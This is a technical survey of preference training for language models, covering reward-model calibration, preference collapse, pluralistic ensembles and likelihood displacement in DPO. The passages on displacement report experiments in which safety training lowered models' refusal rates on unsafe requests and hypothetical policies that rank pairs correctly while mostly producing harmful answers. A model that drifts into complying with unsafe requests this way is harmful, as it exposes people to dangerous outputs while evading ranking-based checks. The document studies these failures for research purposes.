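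Unanimous support for a response would make the correct reward gap infinite, but a single vote is a poor estimate of the share of raters who prefer it. The usual reward-model loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model that memorises individual pairs becomes overconfident. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) replaced the all-or-nothing label with a softer target based on the difference between the two responses' quality scores. In their illustration, a response scoring 10 against one scoring 7 gets a target of about 0.7. They reported better calibration in Gemma and Llama 3 models of that year.

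Even with unlimited votes, a single reward model could not match every pattern of preference. If three raters have the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same reward, predicting 50% for every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how such cycles limit reward models. Pooling raters who use rating scales differently causes a related problem. *PEBS* (2026) observes that the resulting reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

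In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), model scores also correlated less with human scores on items where people disagreed more. For the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the rank correlation was 0.246 across 500 items and 0.167 on the 375 with the most disagreement. These correlations measure discrimination. Some of the drop is expected because responses that divide raters probably differ less in average quality.

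### From rater shares to sampling rates

A perfectly rater-calibrated reward model can still produce a policy whose sampling rates are far from the rater shares. This follows from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, where each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then normalised. For two responses to the same prompt, the normalising constant cancels, leaving

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

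Let a be the share of raters who prefer y₁. If the reward model is calibrated to them, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(a / (1 − a)). Substituting it gives

policy odds = reference odds × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues prove this result for both RLHF and DPO, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training reaches the optimum exactly.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer one response and the reference model assigns the two equal probability. The odds of about 58 to 1 at β = 0.1 mean that the optimal policy samples the preferred response about 98% of the time, counting only those two responses. At β = 1 it samples that response 60% of the time, matching the raters.

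| Raters preferring the response | Sampled at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The right-hand columns are the realistic ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

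Setting β to 1 is not enough to make the policy match the raters if the reference model favours one response. In the earlier example of a single preference pair, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 8%. If 60% of raters choose the preferred response, the policy gives it only 16% of the pair's probability at β = 1 and so ranks the pair incorrectly. At β = 0.1 the policy gives it 88%, which ranks the pair correctly but is still far from 60%.

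Rater calibration in the reward model is not sufficient for distribution calibration in the policy, and it is not necessary either. Suppose a reward model's gaps are all a tenth of the correct size. It predicts 51% where 60% of raters agree, so it is not rater-calibrated. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, however, the optimal policy samples the response most raters prefer exactly 60% of the time, because the policy depends on the reward gap divided by β, and dividing by 0.1 restores the gap to its correct size. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, suggest that β may act as a calibration parameter when the learned reward model is imperfect.

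### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better preference data would not prevent it.

Their main concern was the reference model. If it gives one response almost no probability relative to another, the optimal policy largely keeps that imbalance unless the rewards are large enough to overcome it. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model's relative probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Differences in response length may be one reason.

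Slocum and colleagues instead emphasise the exponent 1/β and attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disagrees and argues that the pressure comes from maximising expected reward, while the KL penalty opposes it. The algebra supports the 2026 paper on the narrow question of what pushes probability toward the favourite. Without the penalty, a policy that maximises reward always gives the top-scoring response, even if only 51% of raters prefer it, and raising β brings the policy closer to the reference model.

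Slocum and colleagues still identify a real defect in the penalty. KL divergence combines two terms, one that rewards spreading probability widely (entropy) and one that rewards staying on responses the reference model finds likely (cross-entropy). Both have the same weight, β, so a developer who wants more variety must also accept a stronger pull toward the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own weight, α, and the optimum becomes

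policy odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (a / (1 − a))^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the response that started at 1%, while the other started at 8%, would get 55% of the pair's probability. That is much closer to the raters' 60% than 16% or 88% is.

Xiao and colleagues removed the reference model's influence, using only an entropy term with a weight of 1. In theory, this makes the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly, but OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, where lower is usually better) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model trained on real responses may not score them low enough. They then restored the pull toward the reference model for responses to which that model assigns low probability. This version reduced the divergence between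 the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B.

Slocum and colleagues found some direct evidence of narrowed output. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with DPO and asked it for short stories about a doctor, and it frequently reused the same name and family relationship. Raising the usual sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution one token at a time, gave more variety but also produced non-words. The repetition shows a loss of diversity, but it doesn't show how far the policy was from any particular target, because no one had specified what the distribution of names should be.

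Opinion surveys provide such a target. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) compared models' predicted answers with those of people in different countries. It defined majority-default collapse as concentrating probability on one option when many respondents support others. In the GlobalOpinionQA dataset, 56.8% of question-country pairs had no answer with more than 60% support, as did 41.8% in the VITAL dataset. Direct prompting put too much probability on one answer in these divided cases. Where the public largely agreed, the methods tested gave similarly concentrated predictions. These results show a mismatch with survey answers, but they don't isolate preference training as the cause.

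### Matching raters with several reward models

The case for matching rater shares is strongest when people disagree about values or taste. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 55% of survey respondents choose a higher minimum wage as the best way to reduce income inequality, and the rest divide among three other policies. A model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time could reinforce a dominant view among millions of users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review of the field, describes a growing number of proposals for pluralistic alignment, which aims to represent several perspectives instead of one aggregate.

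Halpern and colleagues propose doing this with an ensemble of reward models. Each member has a weight and votes for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of votes for each response equals the share of people who prefer it. Its calibration error is the average squared difference between these shares, over prompts and over pairs of responses sampled from a base policy.

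When people split 60 to 40 over a pair of responses, a single reward model's vote goes entirely to one response, so its squared error is at least 0.16. Two reward models that disagree, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 to match the split, have a combined error of zero. Developers can train a separate policy on each reward model and choose between the policies at random according to the weights. Even if a low β makes each policy almost always give the response its reward model scores higher, users as a whole receive the two responses in roughly the right proportions, because the random choice of policy preserves the disagreement.

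The ensemble can be small. A random sample of k people has an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k) on any pair, so 25 people's reward functions would be enough for an expected squared error of 0.01, however large the population. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find an exactly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with all the true shares known.

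The paper also addresses the worry that some ensemble members might represent extreme views. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, at most a quarter of the weight can go to reward functions that disagree with the population more than five times as often as the best possible single function does. Removing those members leaves a squared error of at most 0.0625. This bound is loose, and it doesn't settle which unusual views should be removed.

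Halpern and colleagues built ensembles by training reward models one at a time, fitting each new one to the errors left by the previous ones. They used Meta-Llama-3-8B and four datasets with several ratings per pair. The average majority share ranged from 63% to 84% across the datasets, one of which, PersonalLLM, used model-based scores instead of human raters. On all four, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than any single all-or-nothing voter could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

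That benchmark is easier to beat than it may seem. A single Bradley-Terry model can forecast 60% through the size of its reward gap, which would leave no error on that pair, but the comparison counts only which response the model scores higher. Halpern and colleagues defend this choice partly by arguing that policies mostly follow the order of rewards. At β = 0.1, that is a reasonable approximation for clear majorities but a poor one when only 51% prefer a response, since the optimal policy then samples that response only 60% of the time. They also tested the ensemble's diversity by having its members rank 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts, instead of training separate policies. The rankings differed, but this doesn't show that a set of trained policies would reproduce the population's shares.

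### When a policy should not match its raters

Proportional sampling makes little sense for questions of fact. If 90% of raters recognise the correct dose of a medicine, a policy that matches them gives a wrong dose one time in ten. The same problem arises when the probabilities represent the model's own uncertainty. If a model has well-calibrated confidence of 70% in one answer and 30% in another, always giving the more likely answer is right 70% of the time, while sampling in proportion is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The better policy is to give the more likely answer and report 70% confidence, which satisfies confidence calibration without proportional sampling.

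Similarly, if a minority of raters would accept dangerous instructions, that is no reason for a model to give such instructions to the same share of users. Halpern and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a shared standard for safety, and say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues. They add that answers that seem neutral can also be biased, and that too many refusals make a system less useful.

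Raters also make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. Much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise. If everyone would prefer the same response on reflection but 30% click the wrong button, a model that matches the recorded shares reproduces the errors. Overweighting the majority removes them, much as a majority vote does. This may be why Soft Preference Learning worked best at settings between standard preference training and full proportionality.

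A 60% share could therefore reflect disagreement over values, widespread indifference between two equally good wordings, or careless rating. Proportional sampling suits the first two cases but not the third, and the shares alone can't distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same pairwise shares, so even perfect pairwise data would not identify the groups behind a disagreement. Asking the same people again would help separate firm preferences from noise.

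Matching shares of opinion also requires choosing whose opinions to match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a claim of pluralism must specify whose preferences define success, since a country and a demographic group within it can have different distributions even in the same survey. The paid contractors who supply many preference labels are not a random sample of either. Proportional sampling represents a population only across many conversations. Someone who asks once about income inequality gets one randomly drawn opinion, and would probably learn more from an answer that sets out the main views.

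Distribution calibration is a sensible goal for outputs that can legitimately vary and that many people will see, such as fiction, recommendations or simulated surveys, but it is a poor general standard for an assistant.

### Pairwise, top-k and full-ranking calibration

Even where matching people's preferences is the goal, getting every pair right may not be enough. Thies and colleagues show this by treating calibration as a property of a probability distribution over complete rankings. They define three main forms:

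- **Full-ranking calibration** requires that, among all the cases where a model predicts a particular distribution over rankings, the observed rankings follow that distribution.
- **Pairwise calibration** applies the same condition to the order of each pair of items, ignoring everything else. It is the two-item case of what they call sub-k calibration, which covers the order within any set of k items.
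- **Top-k calibration** applies it to which items take the first k places, and in what order. For k = 1, this means only the favourite.

Full-ranking calibration implies both pairwise and top-k calibration, because the probability of any partial result is the sum of the probabilities of the complete rankings consistent with it. The reverse does not hold, and neither pairwise nor top-k calibration implies the other.

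In the counterexample, people's rankings of three items are spread evenly over the six possible orders, but the model puts too much probability on one order and its reverse.

| Order | True share | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The model correctly gives A a 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2 chance of ranking above B, and it correctly gives 1/2 for the other two pairs as well. But its probabilities are wrong for all six complete orders and for which item comes first. Each item is the favourite of a third of people, while the model gives A and C a 5/12 chance each of being first and B only 1/6.

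This affects the ensembles of Halpern and colleagues. Two equally weighted reward functions, one ranking the responses A, B, C and the other C, B, A, match this population on every pair. But a policy trained hard on the first would give A and one trained hard on the second would give C, so users would almost never receive B, the favourite of a third of the population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that correcting it would require richer data, such as full rankings or choices of the best response from a larger set.

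With a strong enough assumption, pairwise probabilities can determine the probabilities of longer rankings. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings, makes such an assumption, but the results depend on how well it holds. Thies and colleagues tested several ranking methods on surveys of German political parties and on film ratings. A method that learned each pair separately had the best pairwise calibration. When they used Plackett-Luce to turn its pairwise probabilities into a distribution over full rankings, that distribution was poorly calibrated.

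Thies and colleagues also define weaker versions that check one ranking's probability at a time and pool all the cases where the model gave that ranking the same probability. Errors in different cases can then cancel out, as they did when the clinic gave every patient a risk of 15%.

Calibration is difficult to measure over long rankings. Fifteen films can be ranked in about 1.3 trillion orders, so nearly every predicted probability is tiny, and the expected calibration error is close to zero however bad the model is. Thies and colleagues recommend starting with pairs and moving to longer rankings only if the pairwise error is acceptable. If the pairwise error is above about 0.1, we can conclude that the longer rankings are miscalibrated too.

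### Calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues then applied top-1 calibration to the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several responses can be correct. Each remaining prompt comes with four responses, one of them correct. They used the Plackett-Luce model to turn the four reward scores for each prompt into probabilities that each response was the best, then calculated the expected calibration error of all these probabilities, using ten bins.

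Better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. Models' ranking by calibration error correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with their leaderboard ranking. Among categories, the correlation was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a reward model can detect off-topic responses, and weakest for Math and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more a matter of degree in Safety and Focus, whereas one small error can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, which makes confidence a weaker guide to correctness.

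The correlation is an empirical finding about these models, and the definitions don't guarantee it. Rescaling a model's scores changes its calibration but not its accuracy. A useless model that gave all four responses a probability of 25% would have a calibration error of zero, like the clinic's constant forecast. Overconfidence may also explain part of the observed correlation. If most reward models are overconfident, a model that gets more answers right will have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, even if it is no better at estimating its confidence.

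The target in this experiment was the benchmark's correct answer rather than the share of raters who preferred a response, so it resembles a test of confidence calibration applied to a reward model instead of a policy. A reward model could do well on it and still misjudge how divided people are over two acceptable responses. It could also predict rater shares accurately but do badly on the test, because raters often prefer a persuasive wrong answer. Thies and colleagues leave open whether better calibration on this measure leads to better policies.

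## Why correct pairwise ranking can leave probability in the wrong place

A preference pair compares two responses to a prompt and gives no information about the others, which can end up with most of the probability. A policy can therefore rank every training pair correctly and still give mostly bad answers.

### Two policies with the same loss

For any one pair, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Multiplying both of the policy's probabilities by the same factor k adds β log k to each reward, which leaves the difference and the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. Both probabilities can fall while the loss improves, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Once the gap is wide, the gradient on the pair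 is close to zero, so the loss does little to restore the preferred response's probability if it has fallen.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the training data show only that A beats B. Training could produce either of these policies:

| | Reference model | Policy one | Policy two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.40 | 0.792 | 0.0396 |
| Probability of B | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |
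| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Implicit reward of A (β = 0.1) | 0 | +0.07 | −0.23 |
| Implicit reward of B (β = 0.1) | 0 | −0.39 | −0.69 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Policy two's probabilities for A and B are a twentieth of policy one's. Both policies make A 99 times as probable as B, so their loss, margin, reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are identical, but policy one samples A 79% of the time and policy two samples it 4% of the time. The loss stays the same whatever the total probability of A and B, as long as A gets 99% of it.

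The only warning in a training log would be the negative implicit reward of A under policy two.

The penalty in RLHF does distinguish the two policies because it covers every response. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.51 for policy one and 1.41 for policy two, so policy one does better on the RLHF objective unless the reward model scores C above A. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *C2-DPO* that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the preference data. This penalty can be negative. In the example it is 0.51 for policy one and −0.09 for policy two, so it becomes a small bonus for moving probability to C.

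At the optimum of this second objective, a response in the data provably falls to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its probability under the reference model if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet, since the data contains two responses and the number outside it is practically unlimited. The proof doesn't show that DPO must behave this way, because the DPO loss also follows from the ordinary RLHF objective. In experiments, a larger β kept a DPO-trained Zephyr-7B closer to its reference model, even on newly sampled responses.

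### Comparing every pair would fix the distribution

If the log-odds are correct for every pair of possible responses, the ambiguity disappears. Let p be the target distribution, and suppose that both p and the policy π give every response some probability. Correct log-odds mean that, for all y and y′,

log [π(y) / π(y′)] = log [p(y) / p(y′)]

Rearranging gives π(y) / p(y) = π(y′) / p(y′), so this ratio is the same number c for every response. Then π(y) = c · p(y), and summing both sides over all responses gives c = 1, so the policy equals the target distribution.

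Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove that if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, the best-fitting reward model recovers the raters' underlying preference distribution up to a constant factor. Using a policy's log-probability as the reward removes that factor, because a policy's probabilities sum to one. In a simulation, a small network trained on 32,768 comparisons between points on a line recovered a two-peaked distribution.

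This is consistent with the earlier example of three items and six possible orders. In that example, the pairwise probabilities did not fully determine a distribution over rankings, whereas the distribution here is over the responses themselves.

The data don't need to contain every pair. In the A, B and C example, one more comparison would be enough. If the correct odds are 99 to 1 for A over B and 3.96 to 1 for A over C, the three probabilities must be in the ratio 99 : 1 : 25, which is policy one. In general, n responses need n − 1 comparisons that link them all. If the comparisons form separate groups, they don't constrain the total probability of each group. A typical preference dataset has one pair per prompt, which makes one group of two and leaves every other response on its own.

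Even perfect ranking accuracy on every pair would not determine the probabilities, because 79%, 20% and 1% have the same order as 40%, 35% and 25%. The comparisons also have to supply the odds. But policies one and two have exactly the same odds for A and B, so the difference between them comes entirely from the missing comparisons with C.

Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting the DPO loss into a term that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that doesn't. They show that the regulariser keeps the whole policy near the reference model only if it covers all responses. Standard DPO estimates it from the labelled pairs alone, so it doesn't constrain the whole policy. With the full regulariser, any optimal policy would multiply the probability of every unlabelled response by the same factor, that of the preferred response by a larger factor and that of the rejected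 one by a smaller factor. Policy one fits this pattern, with factors of 1.98 for A, 1 for C and 0.02 for B. Policy two does not, because C's probability grew 4.8-fold while A's shrank to a tenth of its original value.

In a real policy, the probabilities of different responses don't change independently, because training the network on one response also changes its probabilities for similar ones. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single DPO step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and others with similar meaning, lowered that of the rejected one, and barely affected unrelated responses. This generalisation can fill in comparisons missing from the data, but it can also get them wrong.

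### Could recalibration repair the policy?

Whether anything like the recalibration of medical risk models could repair policy two depends on what C is.

Suppose C is harmful. Policy two gives C a higher probability than A, and any adjustment that preserves order keeps C at least as probable as A, so A can never exceed 50% and C can never fall below a third. Flattening the distribution by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling would raise A from 4% to 17% but leave C at 82%. Correcting the order requires the missing comparison between A and C, which would show that C is worse.

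Now suppose the target is 50% for C, 40% for A and 10% for B. Policy two has the right order, and its only error is that its probabilities are too extreme. An order-preserving adjustment could fix them without any new information about which response is better, just as recalibration fixed the clinic's model two.

One can describe policy two's failure as poor calibration, because it ranks every pair in the data correctly but its probabilities do not match the target. One can also describe it as poor ranking on responses that nobody measured. Unlike the c-statistic, which covers all the relevant pairs of patients, ranking accuracy here covers one pair out of three. If the correct order is A, C, B, policy one ranks all three pairs correctly and policy two ranks only two. On this second reading, the medical counterpart is a risk model tested on only some kinds of patient.

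A policy that orders responses differently from its target can't match the target's probabilities either, so the error can accurately be described as one of ranking or of probability. But when a bad response outranks a good one, the ranking description is more useful because it suggests fixing the problem with new comparisons.

The calibration reading is stronger when bad behaviour is spread over many responses. Suppose we replace C with 9,600 different harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.01%. A, at 3.96%, and B, at 0.04%, now both rank above every harmful answer, yet 96% of samples are harmful. In principle, an order-preserving adjustment works well here. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 would raise A to 94%.

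Developers can't easily make that adjustment, because sampling temperature, the usual control, acts on one token at a time. If the harmful answers all begin with "Sure" while A and B begin with "Sorry", the first token is "Sure" 96% of the time, even though the policy ranks whole responses correctly. Lowering the temperature makes "Sure" even more likely.

### Displacement when the response is a single token

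*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the probability of preferred responses falls while the preference loss is also falling. Others had already observed this effect. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses toward zero.

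Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if those responses are substantially worse.

To find out where the probability goes, the researchers used a simple task. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single random prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest average fall in the preferred token's probability during training.

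| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
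| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

A larger fall in the preferred token's probability is not necessarily more harmful. The largest fall, in Llama-3-8B, was benign because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalisation or spacing. When the same model was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell less, but some of the lost probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement appeared when the two tokens in the pair were similar in meaning.

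Displacement does not require limited model capacity, long responses, a large training set or initial fine-tuning, all of which had been proposed as causes. It occurred with one prompt and one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues got similar results when they skipped the initial fine-tuning.

### Why the preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss allows displacement but doesn't require it. If a policy were a lookup table with a separate score for each response, gradient descent on the pair A and B would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was 99 times as probable as B, A would have 94% of the probability and C 5%.

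A neural network has no separate scores, so the parameter changes that lower B also affect A. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, work out the effect. Let s₊ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and s₋ the same gradient for the rejected response. After a small DPO step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

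preferred: |s₊|² − s₊ · s₋

rejected: s₊ · s₋ − |s₋|²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives |s₊ − s₋|², which is never negative, so the margin never shrinks, whatever happens to the two probabilities. The preferred response loses probability when s₊ · s₋ is larger than |s₊|². This can happen when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. For example, if the preferred gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.5, and the cosine between them is 0.8, the preferred log-probability changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −1.05, so the margin grows by 0.85. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that the two gradients usually point in similar directions.

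Razin and colleagues analyse where the lost probability goes. A language model turns the prompt into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of this vector and the token's own vector. Training on a pair of one-token responses moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Of the other tokens, those whose vectors point in that direction gain the most probability.

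A one-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Suppose the token vectors are positions on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding by −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, toward agreement. This changes the scores by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and their token vectors also change in training, but subtracting one token's vector from the other's can still remove most of what the two tokens share.

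Longer responses add another mechanism. After the first difference between two responses, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so lowering a rejected token's probability is not balanced by raising a preferred token's probability in the same distribution. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%, and training pushes down the last of these. Because the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, the update raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. After one large step, the leading token has 96%, while the 5% token has dropped to 2% even though training never targeted it.

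*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that off-policy DPO lowered the probability of every tracked response, including the preferred one, and concentrated probability on outputs that were already likely. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected response is improbable from the start. Rejected responses in off-policy data typically are, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) observed when comparing datasets.

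### From similar pairs to failed refusals

Razin and colleagues turned their analysis into a score for finding risky pairs before training. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|²

where H₊ is the sum of the hidden embeddings across the preferred response and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected one. This is the condition for displacement given above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means a more similar pair, and computing it requires only running the model over the data once.

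The score was tested by training each model on groups of 512 pairs, with a different level of similarity in each group. In the UltraFeedback dataset, preferred responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, while those in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

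In their main experiment, they trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. Since both models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

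DPO made the models less safe. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only goal of this training, so this was not the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

The experiment closely resembles the A, B and C example, with two refusals as A and B and compliance as C. Razin and colleagues note that the preferred response generally remained more probable than the rejected one, so the problem would have been hard to detect from ranking accuracy.

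Filtering the data prevented the drop in refusal rates. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. The scores were adjusted because the raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred response's probability, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

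The filter probably helped in two ways. It removed pairs whose gradients interfere with each other, and it left mostly pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, which provide the comparison between A and C that the original data mostly lacked. The experiment doesn't separate these effects or show that filtering is worthwhile in general. Razin and colleagues left open whether it helps with ordinary instruction-following.

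Later evidence is less encouraging. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, removed pairs whose two responses had similar likelihoods, a test that takes less computation than CHES. For a Mistral-7B model, the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers, was 24.1% with all the pairs and 23.9% without the similar ones. Using the similar pairs in a separate step that doesn't optimise the DPO loss raised the win rate to about 27%, so the discarded pairs contained useful information.

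### Newer models and on-policy training

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) provides the clearest later measurements of where probability goes, although they come from a small, older model. Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic's preference data and tracked preferred, rejected and unrelated responses. The margin between preferred and rejected responses grew by 14.45 log units, but the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90, making a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.55, while that of the model's own top choices rose by 5.85.

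They also found a real counterpart to policies one and two in two modified versions of DPO, which both increased the margin by 8.48 log units. The first version lowered the probability of preferred responses by 0.95 log units and that of unrelated responses by 7.82. The second raised the probability of preferred responses by 1.17 log units and lowered that of unrelated responses by only 1.42.

Displacement also occurs on test data and in models that process both images and text. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured a fall in the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses across a test set. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in an image-and-text model, the preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO, then declined along with the rejected one's.

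The harm varies widely between models. When Chen, Wu and colleagues rebalanced the two updates to protect preferred responses, Mistral-7B's average benchmark score after DPO rose from 24.3 to 36.4, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 44.8 to 45.3. On three newer models that Chen, Chen and colleagues tested, ordinary DPO raised the length-controlled win rate, from 12.7% to 15.3% for Qwen3-4B, from 11.2% to 11.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 34.5% to 38.3% for Gemma-3-4B. If displacement occurred in those runs, it did not outweigh the benefits on everyday prompts. Safety training looks more vulnerable, because a model that already refuses most requests will often produce two similar refusals.

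On-policy training should help in theory, because a response that gains a lot of probability soon appears among the samples. Policy two would produce C 96% of the time, so training would lower C's probability if the reward model scored C below A. The refusal experiment had no such feedback because its pairs came from the model as it was before training, so they could not reflect the compliant answers that became common later.

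Training on freshly sampled answers does not entirely prevent correct answers from losing probability. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question, then updates the model to raise the probability of those that score above the group's average and lower that of the rest. For each maths problem, they sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and applied a single update, always starting from the original model. Many correct answers became only slightly more likely, and in the DeepSeek model a significant share became less likely.

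The correct answers that gained the least probability were usually competing with wrong answers that were almost right, or that had the right result in the wrong format. This matches what Razin and colleagues found for similar pairs. Pushing down wrong answers is still useful overall. When Deng and colleagues removed that part of the update, correct answers generally gained more probability, but average performance on maths benchmarks fell by 1.3%.

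Displacement can also accumulate over a long on-policy run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) tracked GRPO training of agents that call a search tool. The probability of correct responses fell, which made the model less confident in its outputs and made later declines steeper, until training collapsed. The risk was greatest when incorrect responses were already improbable and had internal representations close to those of correct ones.

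## Does a policy's ranking accuracy predict what it generates?

A policy can rank its training pairs correctly and still generate bad answers, and poor ranking doesn't rule out good ones. For example, several popular chat models write answers that people like, yet often give the rejected response in a preference pair a higher probability than the preferred one.

### Good chat models with poor rankings

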